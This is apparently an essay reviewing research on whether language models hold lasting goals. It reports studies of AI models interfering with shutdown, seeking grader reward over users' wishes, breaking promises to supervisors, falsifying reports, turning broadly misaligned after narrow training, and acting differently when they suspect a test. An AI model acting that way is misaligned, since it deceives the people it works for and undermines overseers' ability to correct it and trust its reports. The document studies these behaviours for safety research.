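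The result is weaker evidence for external methods than it seems. The auditor had to find a behaviour, so it is not surprising that studying behaviour worked best. The models also did not have to hide that behaviour whenever someone might be testing them. Some of the planted behaviours may not involve goals at all, since a model can flatter people out of habit.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily internal tools find it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models that followed a secret rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold an ordinary conversation, so the researchers retrained them on the same rules by a gentler method. They then tested the logit lens, one of the simplest internal tools, which converts activations partway through a network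 into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. Its results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool may therefore fail because the test model is damaged. Narrow training can also leave traces so obvious that a tool looks better than it is.

### From full explanation to monitoring

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. Two copies of a language model are trained together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Auditors with this tool did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tool also revealed cases in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented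 that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. Engineers would need to find this kind of state in a courier that seeks the charger only when someone is watching.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

Such tools have become more central to the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which previously aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have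 attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already described a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

A partial account may be enough for some purposes. For example, a monitor can be useful if a certain state reliably precedes bad behaviour, whether or not the state causes it. Explaining an incident requires evidence that the state did cause the behaviour. If investigators find that a state representing "this is only a test" was present before a model broke into a computer system, they still have to remove that state and run the episode again to learn whether it made any difference.

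## Whether language models' propensities persist across situations

A language model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but each conversation otherwise starts afresh. A propensity that lasts across conversations must therefore be in the weights, or in notes that the model can reread. Within a conversation, the text can also make the model persist, because an instruction at the top stays in its context through every failed attempt. Someone who watches a model persist in a single episode can't tell whether the weights or the instructions cause this. To find out, researchers can either retrain the model or reword the prompts, while keeping the other unchanged.

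### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model learned to do this, and in conversations unrelated to code it also began to give harmful advice and to write that AI should rule over people. This effect is called emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, about a fifth of the model's answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

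Betley and colleagues then changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was the same. The behaviour that carries over to other situations therefore seems to depend not only on the code but also on what the examples imply about the assistant.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect with bad answers on other subjects, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. The last case rules out the simplest explanation, that narrow training just wears away safety training. The researchers found that the effect is controlled by internal features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable. Strengthening the most effective one, which represents a "toxic persona",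 makes a model misbehave more, and suppressing it makes the model misbehave less. The feature sometimes revealed that a model was misaligned before its sampled answers did.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four models with public weights. They compared each model before and after the harmful training using sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation had grown stronger, while those for safety and for being an assistant had grown weaker. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features could also return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million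 web documents for text that activates these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The model had probably learned a villainous persona long before anyone trained it on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by extracting the relevant set of directions from a model before any harmful training. It then compares edits to those directions with edits to random directions of the same kind. This comparison is as necessary here as it was in Sokoban, where edits based on untrained probes often changed the agent's route.

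All this is good evidence of a lasting propensity, since it is in the weights and shows up in conversations that have little in common, but it is much weaker evidence of a goal. Tolman could say what purpose the kitten's squeezing, biting and clawing all served. The insecure-code model's bad financial advice and its remarks about AI rule don't lead to any one outcome, although the same sort of character would write both.

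The propensity also depends on the situation. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a marker appeared in the prompt, and these models misbehaved on other subjects only when it was present. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that misalignment varies a good deal between questions. A model's activations on a question, recorded before the narrow training, partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, but none made the model clearly better behaved elsewhere without weakening its learning of the narrow task.

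A small amount of training on harmless examples can reverse the change, even when the examples have nothing to do with alignment. Calling the change "lasting" therefore means that it lasts until someone retrains the model, much as a rat trained to press a lever keeps pressing it until the experimenter changes the consequences.

A rival explanation is that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart more than it moves the assistant towards a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test that repeats the harmful training while also training the model to keep answering questionnaires as each of its characters did before. If the assistant still turns harmful while the characters stay distinct, the move towards a villain can happen without that damage. If the misbehaviour disappears, the case for a stable bad character would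 be weaker.

### Setting the grader against the user

Reward-seeking is a better candidate for a goal, because it specifies an outcome. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores what a model produces. The model may come to pursue a high score itself, as the behavioural selection argument allows, or it may pursue what its users and developers want. In ordinary work the two goals look the same, because the grader usually rewards what people want. The engineers had this difficulty with the courier robot while the charger stayed in the corner. As in that case, telling the goals apart requires a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour.

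The obvious way is to write in the prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give two reasons not to. The model may not believe the claim, and it may take the whole setup for a test. They show OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doing exactly that and handing in code in the user's preferred style. So they changed what models believed by training, and left the prompts alone:

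1. Choose a matter of style with no right answer. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact "comprehension" or with a longer loop.
2. Describe an imaginary world where OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Have a language model turn each half of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks.
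3. Train one copy of the model on these documents. Train a second copy on documents from the reverse world, where the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anybody's preference.
5. Compare how often the two copies write comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader and the users like, and never how an AI behaves. Otherwise a copy might simply imitate the AI it had read about. Three kinds of model should then behave differently:

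| What the model does | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleases the grader | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Pleases users | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Writes out of habit | Its usual style | Its usual style |

Planting a belief about the grader alone would be simpler, but Højmark and colleagues tried planting one party's preference at a time and it failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to please its users might write what the grader likes because it infers that the users like it too. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences blocks that inference.

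This experiment closely resembles outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson changed the value of a rat's food while the lever was out of reach. Højmark and colleagues changed which act would earn the grader's approval, also away from the task, but left the value of that approval unchanged. In both cases the subject has to use something it learned elsewhere to decide what to do now, which it couldn't do from habit alone.

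They measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

gap = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of solutions with comprehensions in the two worlds. The logarithm keeps a model's initial rate of using comprehensions from obscuring an effect. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while the same ten-point rise from 89 to 99 per cent multiplies them by about 12.

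To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. For example, on short Python tasks with the users as the other party, the use of comprehensions by the model trained to please the grader differed by 81 percentage points between the two worlds. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to its training, which started from a model that already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means that a small gap in the grader's favour isn't reliable evidence about a model that wasn't deliberately trained to please a particular party.

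They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. At later stages, o3 sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. When the documents set any two of the other parties against each other, how far o3 sided with one over the other changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more willing to act on whatever it read. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

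Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the job then turned out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
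| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Ordinary testing would have ranked the copy with the 9 per cent figure as the most honest of the four, yet its twin, trained the same way up to the last batch of documents, broke its promise nearly nine times in ten. A similar difference appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

This looks much more like a governing propensity than emergent misalignment does. The means range from list comprehensions to broken promises, but they all serve the same outcome. Some internal evidence also supports this interpretation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

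Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks, so a model may seek reward when writing code but not in conversation. A model can also only weigh preferences that it recalls. In one of their transcripts, the late version of o3 recalls the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so it can hardly be choosing between them. In another, it recalls both and sides with the grader. They checked several explanations of this kind, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found none that accounts for the trend.

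The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Training that taught models to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in an attempt to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable reward-seeker. Olmo 3 may have had too little of it, or may have no clear notion of a grader for the documents to work on.

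### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

Varied training fixed goal misgeneralization. Agents that saw the coin in enough different places learned to go for the coin. Varied training can't fix reward-seeking in the same way, because the goal of earning reward matches what is rewarded in every environment the developers add, and it may even make the problem worse.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explains why with a deliberately simple model. Every attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or relies on a trick that suits that environment. Each approach improves with practice, and the one that earns more reward becomes more common during training. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly across environments. Each local trick can be practised in up to 1,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in at most 10 if there are 1,000. Reasoning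 about reward can be practised in all 10,000 attempts in both cases, provided that what the language model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the rest.

In the simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at the start, as long as there were enough environments. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

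The result requires reasoning about reward to give an advantage on average and to carry over at least as well as local tricks do. The model also leaves out any help that practice with one approach gives to the other. A reader of the essay objected that reward-seeking may itself depend on local skill, in which case a network would do better to develop that skill instead. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. One could say the same of trying to do what the user asked. Varied training favours whatever works everywhere, and reward-seeking has an advantage over the intended goal only where graders reward something other than that goal.

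Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a more general theory, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their "trait selection decomposition" quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they have checked it against real training runs. Such measurements could help test the argument about variety, which in *Physics of RL* rests on simulations. If that argument is right, the propensities most likely to survive modern training are those that persist across situations. This would not determine which general strategy wins in a given model, and Olmo 3 shows that it need not be reward-seeking.

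### When clearer instructions remove an apparent drive

In some experiments, language models have interfered with a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished a task. This behaviour can look like a drive for self-preservation, which would be an important propensity if it existed.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines an environment designed by Palisade Research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main job. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. They had changed only the prompt, so its original wording must have caused much of the interference.

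Later tests suggest that ambiguous instructions are only part of the explanation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Rates of interference differed greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, as the Gemini result would suggest. But some models interfered despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Ambiguity doesn't explain that very well, since developers normally intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

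Despite their disagreement, both groups think the models were trying to finish the task, and neither explains the conduct by a general wish to survive. Trying to finish the task is still a propensity, possibly one that comes from training, since graders often reward finished work. The reinterpretation replaces a drive to survive with this one, and leaves open whether the prompt or the weights sustain it.

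Obedience doesn't prove that a drive is absent, either. A hungry rat may leave food alone if touching it brings a shock, but it is still hungry. A model could likewise have a weak tendency to keep itself running that a clear instruction outweighs. An experimenter could look for this tendency by letting the model finish its work and only then announcing the shutdown. A model whose only goal was to complete the task would have no further reason to interfere, but one with the goal of staying on would. This applies Perry's test of the ambitious man, which is to grant the supposed end and see whether the effort continues.

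### Lessons from ape language

Readers can infer more from a striking transcript than it supports. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the earlier researchers were too quick to see human traits in the apes, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

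The best-known case is a chimpanzee called Nim, who produced long strings of signs. Herbert Terrace, who led the project, at first took these for sentences. When he and his colleagues studied the videotapes, they found that Nim was often repeating what a teacher had just signed. In Holt's terms, Nim's signs depended far more on the teacher's signing than on anything Nim had to say.

The shutdown experiments fit this pattern well. A human motive seemed to explain a dramatic episode, and then a change to the prompt altered the result. The contrastive experiment stands up better to the criticism, because it specifies in advance what a reward-seeker would do and compares matched copies over hundreds of trials. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that its transcripts are cherry-picked, but the rates don't depend on them. However, Summerfield and colleagues criticise methods, and a goal may exist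 even if an anecdote is bad evidence for it. Terrace, for example, needed the tapes to conclude that his chimpanzee wasn't using language.

### Errors that serve no goal

A model may also misbehave without pursuing anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two possibilities by asking a model the same question many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent pull towards a particular wrong answer. Variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

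error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and add up squared differences over the four. Four imaginary models then score as follows:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
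| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |

A model that consistently pursued the wrong objective should resemble the first row. In the experiments, errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned and acted, even after controlling for task difficulty. In an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. The paper concludes that some failures of capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a bad goal.

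This counts against treating every failure as a sign of a hidden purpose. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 6 to 0.5 and variance from 4 to 1.5, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent, though both kinds of error have shrunk.

How consistent a model appears also depends on whether one measures its steps or its outcomes. The kitten's movements in the cage vary enormously, and Tolman took this variation, within a class of acts that end in food, as the mark of purpose. Someone who measured only the movements would call the kitten incoherent, even if it reliably got out and ate. When a model chooses among fixed answers, the answer is the outcome, so the two are hard to confuse. In a long task with many routes to the same end, a model's steps can vary widely while its goal stays very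 stable.

### When a model suspects a test

Every experiment here assumes that the model would behave the same way if it were not being tested, but recent models often detect tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

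An investigator assigns the scores using interpretability tools, so they don't depend on the model mentioning its suspicion. A score of 1 means no sign of suspicion, and 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the suspicion isn't linked to anything the model does. At 6 or above, internal evidence indicates that the model, in the words of the definition, "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice".

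As cheema complains, the card gives little or no estimate of which way the awareness changes behaviour or by how much, and an outsider needs that estimate. Suppose a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of all audit transcripts, but never in the 43 per cent where awareness had shaped a choice. The rate in the remaining 57 per cent would then be about 3.5 per cent. If awareness instead made the model more careless, because nothing seemed to be at stake, the rate in that 57 per cent would be below 2 per cent.

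Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't wouldn't show whether suspicion changes its behaviour. Models probably suspect a test more often in strange, high-stakes scenarios, which may lead to misbehaviour for other reasons. Researchers would have to run the same scenario twice, suppress the internal signs of suspicion in one run, and compare the results. They would also need to check that the edit hadn't damaged something else in the model, as a random edit might.

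A model's behaviour thus depends on whether it suspects a test, as well as on the task and the instructions. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly to avoid this problem, but their tasks could still look like tests, and a belief about what graders reward affects a model most when it thinks it is being graded.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers earlier models such as Mythos 5, makes a related distinction between pervasive misalignment and misalignment that depends on context. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, whereas it argues that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. Among its limitations, it lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

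A propensity can persist even if it shows only in certain contexts. Perry's Cain hated Abel while asleep, and the models trained with a marker kept their propensity to behave badly through every conversation without the marker. Safeguards can also hide a propensity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, except that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Both therefore have whatever propensities the weights contain, even where Fable's safeguards would stop the conduct that reveals them in Mythos.
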